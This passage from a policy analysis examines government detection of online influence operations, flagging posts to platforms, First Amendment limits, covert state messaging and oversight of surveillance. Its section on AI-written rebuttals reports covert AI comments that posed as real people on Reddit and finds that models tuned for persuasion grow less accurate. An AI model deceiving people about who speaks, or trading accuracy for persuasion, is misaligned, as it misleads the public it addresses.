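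The studies described here measure the harms of influence operations and monitoring in different units, such as votes, page views and survey answers, and none compares the two directly. Comparing them would require an outcome that both can affect, such as how accurately residents judge what their neighbours think. Forty invented opponents make the data centre look less popular than it is. If 40 real opponents stop posting because they fear the sheriff, it looks more popular than it is, which misleads voters about as much.

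A researcher could recruit residents who agreed to share their feeds and posts, and truthfully tell a random half of them about an existing monitoring programme. Software could hide posts by known fake accounts from another random half, which would be more ethical than showing people extra propaganda. The study would need to track what participants did for at least a year and ask how they felt. It would also need enough non-citizens for their results to be reported separately, and strong guarantees that no agency could obtain the data.

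Effects on votes would be the hardest to detect. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple trial would need about 80,000 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.7 of a percentage point, though data on past votes would reduce that number. Detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share of residents who post would take fewer than 400 people in each group. A small study that finds no effect on votes is therefore weak evidence that a campaign was harmless, but a large chilling effect should be fairly easy to confirm.

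Even with perfect measures of both harms, deciding whether a government should run a detection service would require knowing how much harm the service prevents beyond what platforms and researchers would have prevented without it. Outsiders could begin to estimate this if VIGINUM published how long each account it reported stayed up and how many people saw the account before and after the report.

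## What officials may do with a detection: flagging, rebuttal and covert messaging

How much a detection service helps or harms people depends on what officials do with its findings. Suppose analysts conclude that an office abroad runs 40 of the accounts in the town's data-centre debate. The government could publish that conclusion and its evidence. It could give the account names to X and let the company decide whether to remove them, or press it to do so. The county's water engineer could rebut the claim about the river in a signed post. Officials could also secretly run accounts that pose as local residents who support data centres.

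The 260 real residents can keep posting if officials publish the detection or issue a signed rebuttal. They could lose their accounts if officials report the whole cluster of 300 to a platform. Officials who posted as invented neighbours would deceive the whole town, as the foreign office did.

### What the FBI and CISA told the platforms

Most of the American argument has been about flagging. The FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election caught agents off guard. At first the FBI offered social media companies classified information, which was little use because few of their staff could read it. In 2018 it began giving them unclassified details of accounts it knew belonged to foreign operators, such as usernames and internet addresses, and asked for nothing in return. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S.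 Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) counted 29 meetings with 13 companies in the three months before the 2020 election.

The method worked well in one case that autumn. Two Iranians made a video that threatened American voters and appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The FBI gave the platform technical details that helped it find the video, and the platform removed it. The FBI's director and the director of national intelligence then told the public who was responsible.

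FBI officials described their approach as "actor-driven," meaning they started from intelligence about a foreign operator and did not monitor what people posted. They mostly kept to this, but the inspector general found exceptions. In October 2020 the FBI gave six companies documents that included hashtags it expected Iranian operators to use. Anyone can use a hashtag, so a company that searched for one would also find Americans' posts.

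The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect elections, dealt with domestic posts more directly. Its staff forwarded posts they believed contained election disinformation to platforms for review, a practice known as "switchboarding". Election officials from both parties had urged the agency to do this, according to CNN (2026). A CISA spokesperson told CyberScoop that the agency did not use the practice in the 2022 election cycle.

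The Election Integrity Partnership, the research consortium that reported Americans' posts in 2020, worked alongside the agencies. According to its *EIP Final Report*, the consortium did this work because no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from domestic sources, which left a "critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". Its own analysts filed about four in five of its reports of posts, according to ADN America. Another 16 per cent came from the Center for Internet Security, a body with DHS funding that mostly passed on complaints from election officials.

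### What critics and participants say

Critics say the consortium let officials censor Americans indirectly. A House report quoted by The Maine Wire accused it of routinely flagging conservative posts for "delegitimizing" election results, even when they were accurate. In September 2020, Twitter posts claimed that someone had found thousands of ballots in a dumpster in Sonoma, California. CISA's director, Chris Krebs, personally contacted Alex Stamos, who ran Stanford University's part of the consortium, and the posts came down within an hour of a report being filed. The pictures in the posts showed envelopes from 2018, so the claim was false, but posting it was lawful. A CISA official also told Colorado's election authorities that the agency had flagged parody accounts to Twitter.

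Participants say the companies made their own decisions. FBI officials told the inspector general that they gave no instructions, partly because they did not want the companies to become agents of the government. The records partly support this account. One company told the FBI it had not acted on a tip, and another removed some of the accounts the FBI named and kept the rest. Platforms took no action on about 65 per cent of the links the consortium reported, and removed about 13 per cent.

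Those figures suggest that platforms felt free to refuse, but they don't bear on the critics' other complaint, that a limit on federal authority does little if officials can take their concerns to a private group that has no such limit. The consortium saw the gap in federal authority as a problem to solve, but its critics thought it protected citizens.

The inspector general's report can't settle this dispute because it covered only foreign influence, relied mainly on records from August to early November 2020 for contacts with platforms, and did not examine what the FBI told companies about domestic users.

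### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment lets officials try to persuade a company but not coerce it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable for young people. The commission could not ban books itself, but it wrote to distributors that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers later visited one distributor, which stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship even without a formal ban.

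The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told insurers that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated legal violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. A court must decide whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

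An FBI email about the town's 40 accounts would be hard to judge by these factors. It might be polite and mention no consequences, but it would come from an agency that can investigate the company. In 2023 a federal appeals court did not find the FBI's messages to platforms plainly threatening, but thought the FBI's authority could make its takedown requests seem coercive.

### *Murthy v. Missouri*

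That finding came in a lawsuit that Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals brought in 2022. They claimed federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress their posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and a news story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. District judge Terry Doughty ordered many officials to stop, and the appeals court upheld much of his order.

The Supreme Court reversed it six to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the government caused their injuries. Platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts, and the plaintiffs could not link a particular official's pressure to a particular decision about their own posts. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. The three dissenters thought the officials had, and called their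 conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", as the Louisiana Attorney General notes.

The case went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence. Before they could get it, Donald Trump returned to office and issued an order accusing the Biden administration of censorship. The government now agreed with the plaintiffs, and two former plaintiffs had joined it, one as director of the National Institutes of Health. The parties settled in March 2026.

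The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, although the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* presents the settlement as protecting the speech of the American people. For ten years, the decree bars CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening to punish five platforms unless they suppress protected speech, and from dictating the platforms' moderation decisions. It does not cover the FBI. If an agency breaks the decree, the judge can only order it to withdraw a statement and declare the statement void.

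The decree also lets agencies give platforms information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". CISA could therefore still send X the names of all 300 accounts in the town's cluster, as long as it made no threat. The decree may matter more as a precedent in political argument. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* quotes the Washington Post's editorial board, which hoped that future litigants could use the decree against officials who bully platforms. But the agencies admitted nothing, and no court made a final ruling on the evidence.

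### After the closures

The FBI had no specific policy on its contacts with platforms until February 2024. The new procedure set criteria for sharing information, required supervisors' approval and included guidance for staff on how to avoid pressuring companies. The inspector general considered it an improvement but recommended telling the public about it, because the FBI had classified the document. The Justice Department promised to declassify it, according to Just Security's *Dept of Justice Promises to Declassify Standard Operating Procedure*.

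Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force in February 2025, partly to "end risks of further weaponization", in the words of the memo quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, called the task force "highly politicized" and praised the decision, Newsday reported. CISA put its staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave that month. Stanford had already cut back its research group in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas.

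In August 2025 the government also scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on such campaigns. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported that officials had constitutional concerns about the centre's contacts with social media companies. Two officials in other offices now coordinate intelligence on election threats. The FBI says its Counterintelligence Division and field offices still pursue foreign influence.

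These offices can still detect a campaign, but whom they tell is less clear. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained in his office's *Letter to ODNI DOJ FBI DHS and NSA re Election Security Briefings* (2026) that they had taken no meaningful steps to share information promptly with companies or local election officials. Just before the November midterms, CNN found that these warning channels were at their weakest since 2016, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) notes that platforms and AI companies can limit some of the damage "should they choose".

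Critics of flagging had good reason to want written limits, but the government closed the channel just after it began writing them. It has continued to contact platforms about Americans' posts, and DHS has since subpoenaed them for the names of people who criticise immigration enforcement. A company could ignore the task force's tips, but it may have to go to court to resist a subpoena.

### Government messages to Americans

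Officials can also answer a campaign themselves. The First Amendment does not stop the government from stating its own views, and the decree expressly allows officials to say that a post is wrong. The legal limits mostly apply to messages with a hidden source.

The Smith–Mundt Act of 1948 governs the State Department's information programmes abroad. Congress later barred distribution at home of the material they produce, but relaxed that ban in 2012, so Americans can now get it on request. The State Department and the agency that runs Voice of America still may not use their programme money to influence American public opinion. That rule does not bind other agencies, such as the FBI or DHS.

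A separate law bars intelligence agencies from covert actions "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Because the ban depends on intent, it does not cover a false account that is aimed at foreigners but also reaches Americans on the same platform.

The broadest rule is a clause that Congress has put in spending laws since the early 1950s, forbidding agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, interprets this as a ban on covert propaganda, material that hides the government's role from its audience. In 2015 the GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule by writing a message supporting its clean-water regulations and getting about 980 supporters to share it automatically. The message could have reached around 1.8 million people,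 who had no way to tell that the agency had written it.

Under that reading, a federal agency that invented neighbours who supported data centres would break the law. But enforcement is weak. The GAO can report a violation but can't punish anyone, and in 2005 the Justice Department told agencies that the ban did not cover purely informational material, even if its source was hidden. The federal clause would not bind a state or county government.

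The military has other covert options that do not involve sending messages to the citizens of any country. Weeks before the 2024 election, according to CNN, US Cyber Command attacked the servers of Russian companies that were spreading false stories. One source said this slowed the companies down, though they kept producing material until election day. Officials can carry out an operation like this without keeping files on the Americans who shared the stories.

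### Rebuttals written by AI

Language models could make rebuttal much cheaper, and experiments suggest they can change people's minds. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had a model argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert. The model weakened the beliefs by about the same amount in both groups. If that holds outside the laboratory, a government would gain little by presenting an AI's rebuttal as a person's.

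Trying to make an AI tool's rebuttals more persuasive might make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The training and instructions that made the models most persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

People who discover covert AI persuasion may resent it. In 2025 users of a Reddit debating forum learned that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there for months without telling them. Some accounts had posed as a rape victim or as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results. X took a more open approach that year when it began letting AI systems draft Community Notes, the corrections that appear under posts. X labels these notes and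 shows one only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

There is less evidence of democratic governments using these tools, and most of it concerns audiences abroad. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel's diaspora ministry had paid for a covert campaign aimed at American lawmakers, which used fake accounts and posts written with ChatGPT. The ministry denied involvement. In 2025 the Intercept published a document in which US Special Operations Command asked industry for AI agents to help run influence operations overseas. The request does not show that the military had such a system.

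A personal rebuttal raises another problem, even if it is labelled, because the agency would need a list of residents and their opinions. An AI agent cannot argue with each resident who believes that the data centre will drain the river unless the agency has identified those residents. The water engineer can write a public post without such a list.

### Publishing the evidence

France's VIGINUM can respond less intrusively, by publishing an account of an operation and its technical evidence without naming any citizen who repeated the material. Publication also lets outsiders check the claim, which they could not do with the FBI's private tips. However, a published report can bring a larger audience to a campaign that nobody had noticed. In the town's case, officials could limit this risk by naming the 40 accounts and their operator but leaving out the posts.

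A fixed schedule, like that of the French government's Friday election bulletins, gives officials less room to choose a politically convenient moment to disclose a detection. The United States decides case by case. Under a framework adopted in 2019, agencies send evidence of foreign interference to a group that weighs whether to tell the public. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that intelligence officials planned to keep using the framework in 2026.

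Politicians can also publicly attribute influence efforts outside any such process, but an attribution is only as useful as the evidence published with it. In July 2026, Trump alleged in a televised address that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, the conduct he cited was the legal acquisition of voter rolls.

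### Separating detection from action

VIGINUM detects operations but cannot remove a website or prosecute anyone. When it reported Storm-1516's fake news sites, the domain registry AFNIC checked the owners' identities itself before suspending the sites. A second body can catch a mistake only if it makes its own check. If X removed every account on a government list without checking, separating detection from removal would not protect the town's 260 residents.

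The main benefit of separation is that the offices that detect speech would have less power to frighten people or retaliate against them. A company is less likely to treat a tip as a threat if it comes from an office that can't investigate the company. An office with no agents could not easily move from studying a group to disrupting it, as the FBI did in COINTELPRO.

Separation would also slow the response to cases like the Iranian video, where the FBI could use intelligence, contact the platform and support a prosecution within one organisation. Officials can also easily get around a formal boundary by phone, as Krebs did in the Sonoma case. Requiring every request to go through a written, logged channel would at least leave a record.

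## Which forms of oversight find abuse

A log of officials' requests protects people only if someone outside the office reads it and can act on it. Supporters of a written remit count on courts, parliaments and watchdogs to do that. Those who want the state to stay out expect such bodies to intervene years late, as mostly happened in the programmes described so far.

| Programme and starting year | Who first exposed it | How long it had run |
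|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK, 1945 | Congressional investigators and reporters | 30 years |
| COINTELPRO, 1956 | Burglars who sent files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania to newspapers | Nearly 15 years |
| Army files on civilians, 1965 | A former Army captain, in a magazine | About 5 years |
| Operation CHAOS, 1967 | New York Times | 7 years |
| MINARET, 1967 | Justice Department lawyers | 6 years, or 8 before the public knew |
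| FBI investigation of CISPES, 1983 | A legal organisation, using the Freedom of Information Act | 5 years |
| NSA interception without court orders, 2001 | New York Times | 4 years |
| New York police mapping of Muslim neighbourhoods, about 2003 | Associated Press | About 8 years |
| Memphis police monitoring of activists | Activists and the ACLU of Tennessee, in court | Unclear |
| Canadian police's Project Wide Awake, about 2017 | The Tyee | About 2 years |
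| Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator | NRC | Several years |
| British Counter Disinformation Unit, 2019 | Big Brother Watch, using subject access requests | 3 to 4 years |
| Dutch army centre, 2020 | NRC | 8 months |
| Canadian military's pandemic plan, 2020 | The chief of the defence staff | Weeks |
| Homeland Security reports on journalists, 2020 | Washington Post | Weeks |
| FBI searches for protesters and donors, 2020 | Justice Department lawyers | 1 to 2 years, or 3 before the public knew |
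| Postal Service searches on protests, 2021 | Yahoo News | Weeks |
| ICE's log of criticism, 2025 | Christian Science Monitor and the University of California, Berkeley | Just over 1 year |

News organisations exposed eight of these 18 programmes on their own and a ninth together with a university. Justice Department lawyers found two others, and Canada's top general found one. No inspector general, data protection authority or ethics committee was the first to uncover any of them.

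The table understates official oversight because it leaves out cases where a watchdog quietly stopped a bad search and no scandal followed. Programmes from the past decade seem to surface faster, but this may be partly because those still hidden cannot be in the table yet.

To find abuse, journalists and campaigners usually needed an insider or a legal right to records. Christopher Pyle knew about the Army's files because he had served in Army intelligence, and Big Brother Watch relied on people's right to see their own data. Officials can block both routes. Homeland Security's intelligence office circulated reports on two journalists who had published its leaked documents, and the former FBI analyst Jill Fields says her supervisors discouraged staff from writing things down.

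### Courts and the need to prove an injury

A federal judge can order an agency to hand over documents, delete a file or stop a programme. But a judge can act only when someone sues, and that person must show an injury of their own to have standing.

The rule for surveillance comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the Army's files on civilians. After the 1967 Detroit riots, Army intelligence began collecting information about public activities that might lead to disorder and storing the reports in a computer at Fort Holabird, Maryland. According to the majority, most of the information came from newspapers and other publications, and the rest from police and from agents who attended public meetings. The plaintiffs, who took their facts from Pyle's magazine article, did not claim that the Army had done anything to them in particular. They argued that the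 system's existence discouraged people from speaking.

The Court ruled against them five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" is not enough without a specific harm or the threat of one. In earlier cases where the Court had accepted chilling effects, the government had used some power over the plaintiff. For example, Arizona had kept a woman out of the legal profession because she would not answer a question about the organisations she had belonged to, and New York had dismissed teachers over their political associations.

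The plaintiffs' lawyer weakened their case by conceding that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves but spoke for millions of less courageous Americans. Burger answered that nobody can sue over someone else's injury. This leaves a gap, because people silenced by the Army are unlikely to sue, and anyone bold enough to sue will struggle to prove that it silenced them.

Justice William Douglas, who dissented, called the objection to standing "too transparent for serious argument". He cited allegations that the Army kept files on nearly every activist group in the country and sent undercover agents into some of them.

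In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702 and lost, also by five to four. They could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Some had paid to travel abroad so that they could talk to contacts in person, but the majority held that people cannot gain standing to sue by spending money to avoid surveillance they only fear. The government keeps its list of targets secret, and a court will not help plaintiffs obtain proof that they were monitored unless they already have it.

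A resident of the town who heard about the detection tool and stopped posting about the data centre would therefore probably lose in court. People have a better chance once an agency has acted against them, as it did against the Tufts student Rümeysa Öztürk, or can threaten to. The unions that won the October 2026 ruling on standing represent non-citizens whose visas the government can cancel. This is a problem for anyone who wants to separate detection from action, because residents would find it harder to sue an American office that had no power over them, even though it would frighten them less.

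A case that gets past standing can uncover facts that nobody else has. Sworn testimony in the university professors' lawsuit revealed within months that ICE had taken most of its names from Canary Mission's website. Most cases take much longer. Antiwar.com won deletion of the FBI's memo after 15 years. Hamadanchy told a House task force in January 2026 that a federal court had attributed at least 204 burglaries to COINTELPRO. The court did so in 1986, 30 years after the programme began.

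### Congress and parliaments

Burger thought supervising the Army's judgement was a job for Congress, through its committees and its control of spending. Committees can summon officials, read classified files and cut budgets, and they can open an inquiry without an injured person bringing a complaint.

In the Army's case, a Senate investigation helped to end much of the monitoring before the Supreme Court decided that the plaintiffs could not sue over it. A subcommittee took up the matter soon after Pyle's article appeared in January 1970. While it was investigating, the Army cut the system back and destroyed its computer records and a document that the plaintiffs called a blacklist.

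The Church Committee had the same strength and also depended on the press. The Senate created it by 82 votes to 4 in January 1975, a month after the New York Times described the CIA's domestic spying. According to Hamadanchy, it interviewed 800 witnesses in 16 months, and members of both parties supported all 14 of its reports. But before the committee existed, Congress had missed or tolerated the FBI's investigation of the NAACP for decades.

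Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in response. Hamadanchy argues that they became protective of secret programmes over time. The NSA's interception without court orders supports that view. Officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders on it from 2001, but secrecy rules kept those leaders from consulting their staff, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in 2005. Hamadanchy also argues that members hesitate to restrain a president of their own party. If so, committees should work best when the president's opponents control them, as they did in 1975 and will from January 2027.

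Parliaments elsewhere have a similar record. British ministers answer to parliament for the National Security Online Information Team, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch, not parliament, revealed what the team's predecessor had written about MPs.

### Inspectors general, regulators and privacy officers

An American inspector general works inside an agency, has investigators and a right to its records, and reports to the agency's head and to Congress. Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them. Yahoo News exposed a Postal Service monitoring programme in 2021, and the service's inspector general confirmed in 2022 that some of the programme's searches had exceeded postal inspectors' authority. At the CIA, the inspector general's staff could not see the files of the project that supplied information to CHAOS.

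Inspectors general are better at finding routine breaches than hidden programmes. In 2016, for instance, New York City's inspector general found that the police had continued investigations after their authorisation expired. A reporter or judge without access to the files would probably have missed this.

Data protection authorities can investigate without an injured plaintiff, so they avoid the standing problem. Canada's privacy commissioner reported on Project Wide Awake in February 2024, five years after The Tyee's story. Britain's regulator closed its inquiry into the Counter Disinformation Unit without a full investigation, though its intervention in a freedom-of-information dispute helped campaigners obtain the successor team's draft rules. France's CNIL can object before a decree takes effect, and a count of scandals would not show the effect of its objections. The French ethics committee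 now supervises VIGINUM's daily work, but officials have not named a practice that the committee changed.

Agencies also have their own privacy officers. In the Netherlands, the defence ministry's data protection officer found that the army centre had processed personal data without a legal basis, but only after the minister had halted its work. The officer could have raised the problem in March 2020 if consulted before the analysts began.

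### American watchdogs since January 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, is the closest American counterpart to a data protection authority for intelligence work. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) recounts that Bush administration officials heavily edited the board's first report, after which a member resigned. Congress made the board independent in 2007. No party can hold more than three of its five seats. When Edward Snowden's documents appeared in 2013, some members of Congress seemed not to know the board existed.

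On 21 January 2025, a White House official emailed two Democratic members of the board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and gave them two days to resign. They refused, and President Trump dismissed them. Since the chair was due to leave, only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The Record explained that a single member cannot open or close projects, but the staff can continue work the board had already approved. Williams said the board was still "open for business" and had lacked a quorum before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

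PCLOB staff produced the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) in April, when Congress was deciding whether to renew the law. The report largely praised the programme, and civil-liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In 2023 a fuller board had found little justification for the FBI's nearly 5 million searches for Americans between 2019 and 2022. The dismissal of board members may partly explain the change in tone, but the FBI had also cut those searches sharply by 2024, so there was less to criticise.

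LeBlanc and Felten sued. A judge reinstated them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order on 1 July, reasoning that the law did not clearly limit the president's power to remove members. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The Supreme Court's ruling of 29 June 2026 ended the 90-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence.

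Even if the two dismissed members won their case, the board would still lack the three members it needs for a quorum. Felten's term has run out, so a ruling could restore only LeBlanc.

Other watchdogs have lost people or rank:

- In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to dismiss nearly all of the roughly 150 staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates the public's complaints. The department said that the office obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, it promised to keep doing the work the law requires.
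- In October 2025 the Pentagon closed the office that had overseen privacy, civil liberties and intelligence work since 2021. Its predecessors dated back to the reforms that followed the military's spying on Americans. The duties moved to a directorate in the department's administrative branch, so the work has not stopped, but the official in charge no longer has the rank of an assistant to the secretary.
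- Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, though not those at the Justice Department or Homeland Security. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed new heads for several oversight and workforce bodies. Newhouse (2026), in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*, noted that the administration had shrunk or weakened several of them.

The GAO works for Congress, so the president cannot dismiss its head. But the president nominates that person, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Nominations* (2026) hearing in November considered Eric Ueland, who has been a senior official in Trump's budget office.

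Hamadanchy asked Congress for a new Church Committee. He also supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not for Sale Act, which the House passed in the previous Congress. The Act would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. It could restrict ICE's use of phone-location products such as Webloc, but it would do little to protect people whose posts are already public.

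### The budget office's AI rules

The main federal rule on agencies' use of AI is memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra checks for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Under the memo, officials should presume that certain uses are high-impact, including social media monitoring for law enforcement. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, keep monitoring it, train the staff who run it, keep humans in charge and offer people a way to appeal.

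Agencies can avoid the required checks in two ways. The chief AI officer can decide in writing that a listed use is not high-impact in practice. An agency could argue, for instance, that its software only suggests accounts to an analyst, who makes the decision. The officer can also waive a check that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies have to report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries of them, but the official who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants it.

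The budget office also collects annual inventories of AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611, of which agencies marked 445 as high-impact, according to Caputo. Reporters can learn from an inventory that a tool exists, whereas no one outside the Army knew even that much in 1969. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) points out that the inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses. A search for foreign influence operations could easily count as a national-security use. The paper also cites a GAO audit that found agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

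Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest a check that outsiders could run. They ran an AI-text detector over 3,068 public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources and found that the share of AI-written text had risen from almost nothing in 2021. Reporters could use the method to spot an agency that uses AI without declaring it. But it works only on published writing, and software that reads residents' posts may leave no published trace.

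The memo does not cover federal grants either. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes how public housing officials bought cameras with grant money meant for crime prevention, then used them to look for lease violations and justify evictions. The housing department told members of Congress that nobody had broken the grant's rules, and banned automated surveillance only in later grants. Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine programmes set AI-specific conditions or criteria. If the town's sheriff bought monitoring software with a federal grant, the purchase would probably not be subject to the memo's checks or appear in the inventory.

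### What an auditor would need

Suppose an auditor visits the town a year after the search for the foreign office's 40 accounts. Under the agency's policy, analysts were supposed to look only for foreign operators. To find out whether they did, the auditor needs records. The software can produce these automatically if someone required them from the start.

| Record | What the auditor could learn | Where it is in force |
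|---|---|---|
| Every query and prompt, with the user's name and reason | Whether analysts looked for fake accounts or for opponents of the data centre | FBI searches of Section 702 data; no social media programme described here has shown outsiders such a log |
| The exact model version and settings | Whether the same search would flag the same residents again | No known case |
| Error rates for each community | Whether the tool wrongly flags some groups more often | No published case; M-25-21 requires testing in general |
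| Deletion records | Whether the 260 residents' posts are gone | Britain has time limits, but publishes no proof of deletion |
| An expiry date | Who renewed the programme, and why | Section 702 and New York police investigations |
| Notice to people affected | Whether anyone had a chance to object | No known monitoring programme |

Justice Department lawyers could catch the analyst who searched for campaign donors because the FBI's system had kept the searches. With a language model, the log has to include the prompt, because "find accounts that copy each other" and "find people stirring up anger about the data centre" could run on the same software and the same 9,000 posts, and only the second would select residents for their opinions.

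A supplier can also replace a model without telling the agency's analysts, and the new one may flag different people. Caputo proposes recording each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions in a "Model and System Dossier", and requiring a new legal process when a model changes enough. These measures would give the auditor much of the information in the table's first three rows. Caputo would also have judges defer to agencies that audit their systems properly. That suits decisions people know about, such as a refused benefit, but residents in a monitoring database have no decision to appeal, so a judge might never see the audit.

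Agencies cannot keep these records if their suppliers withhold them, as New York's police have found with their social media tools. A contract could require suppliers to confidentially disclose keywords, versions and error rates to an auditor.

Deletion protects residents but can destroy evidence, as it did with most of the British team's reports on the 2024 election. The Army faced the same conflict in 1970 and kept one copy of the relevant records for the lawsuit. When an agency deletes posts, it could record how many it held, which search collected them and when it erased them, without keeping names. The auditor could then still check whether the search was within the agency's remit.

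Notice is the hardest to provide, because telling the holders of 4,000 accounts about an investigation would also alert the foreign office. American wiretap law offers a partial solution, since people named in a wiretap order in a criminal case normally receive notice within 90 days after it ends, unless a judge allows a delay. An agency could do the same for people whose accounts an analyst examined individually or whose names it passed on, and publish only a total for everyone else. For the 260 residents whom the software had only put in a cluster, deleting their data early would be more useful than notifying them.
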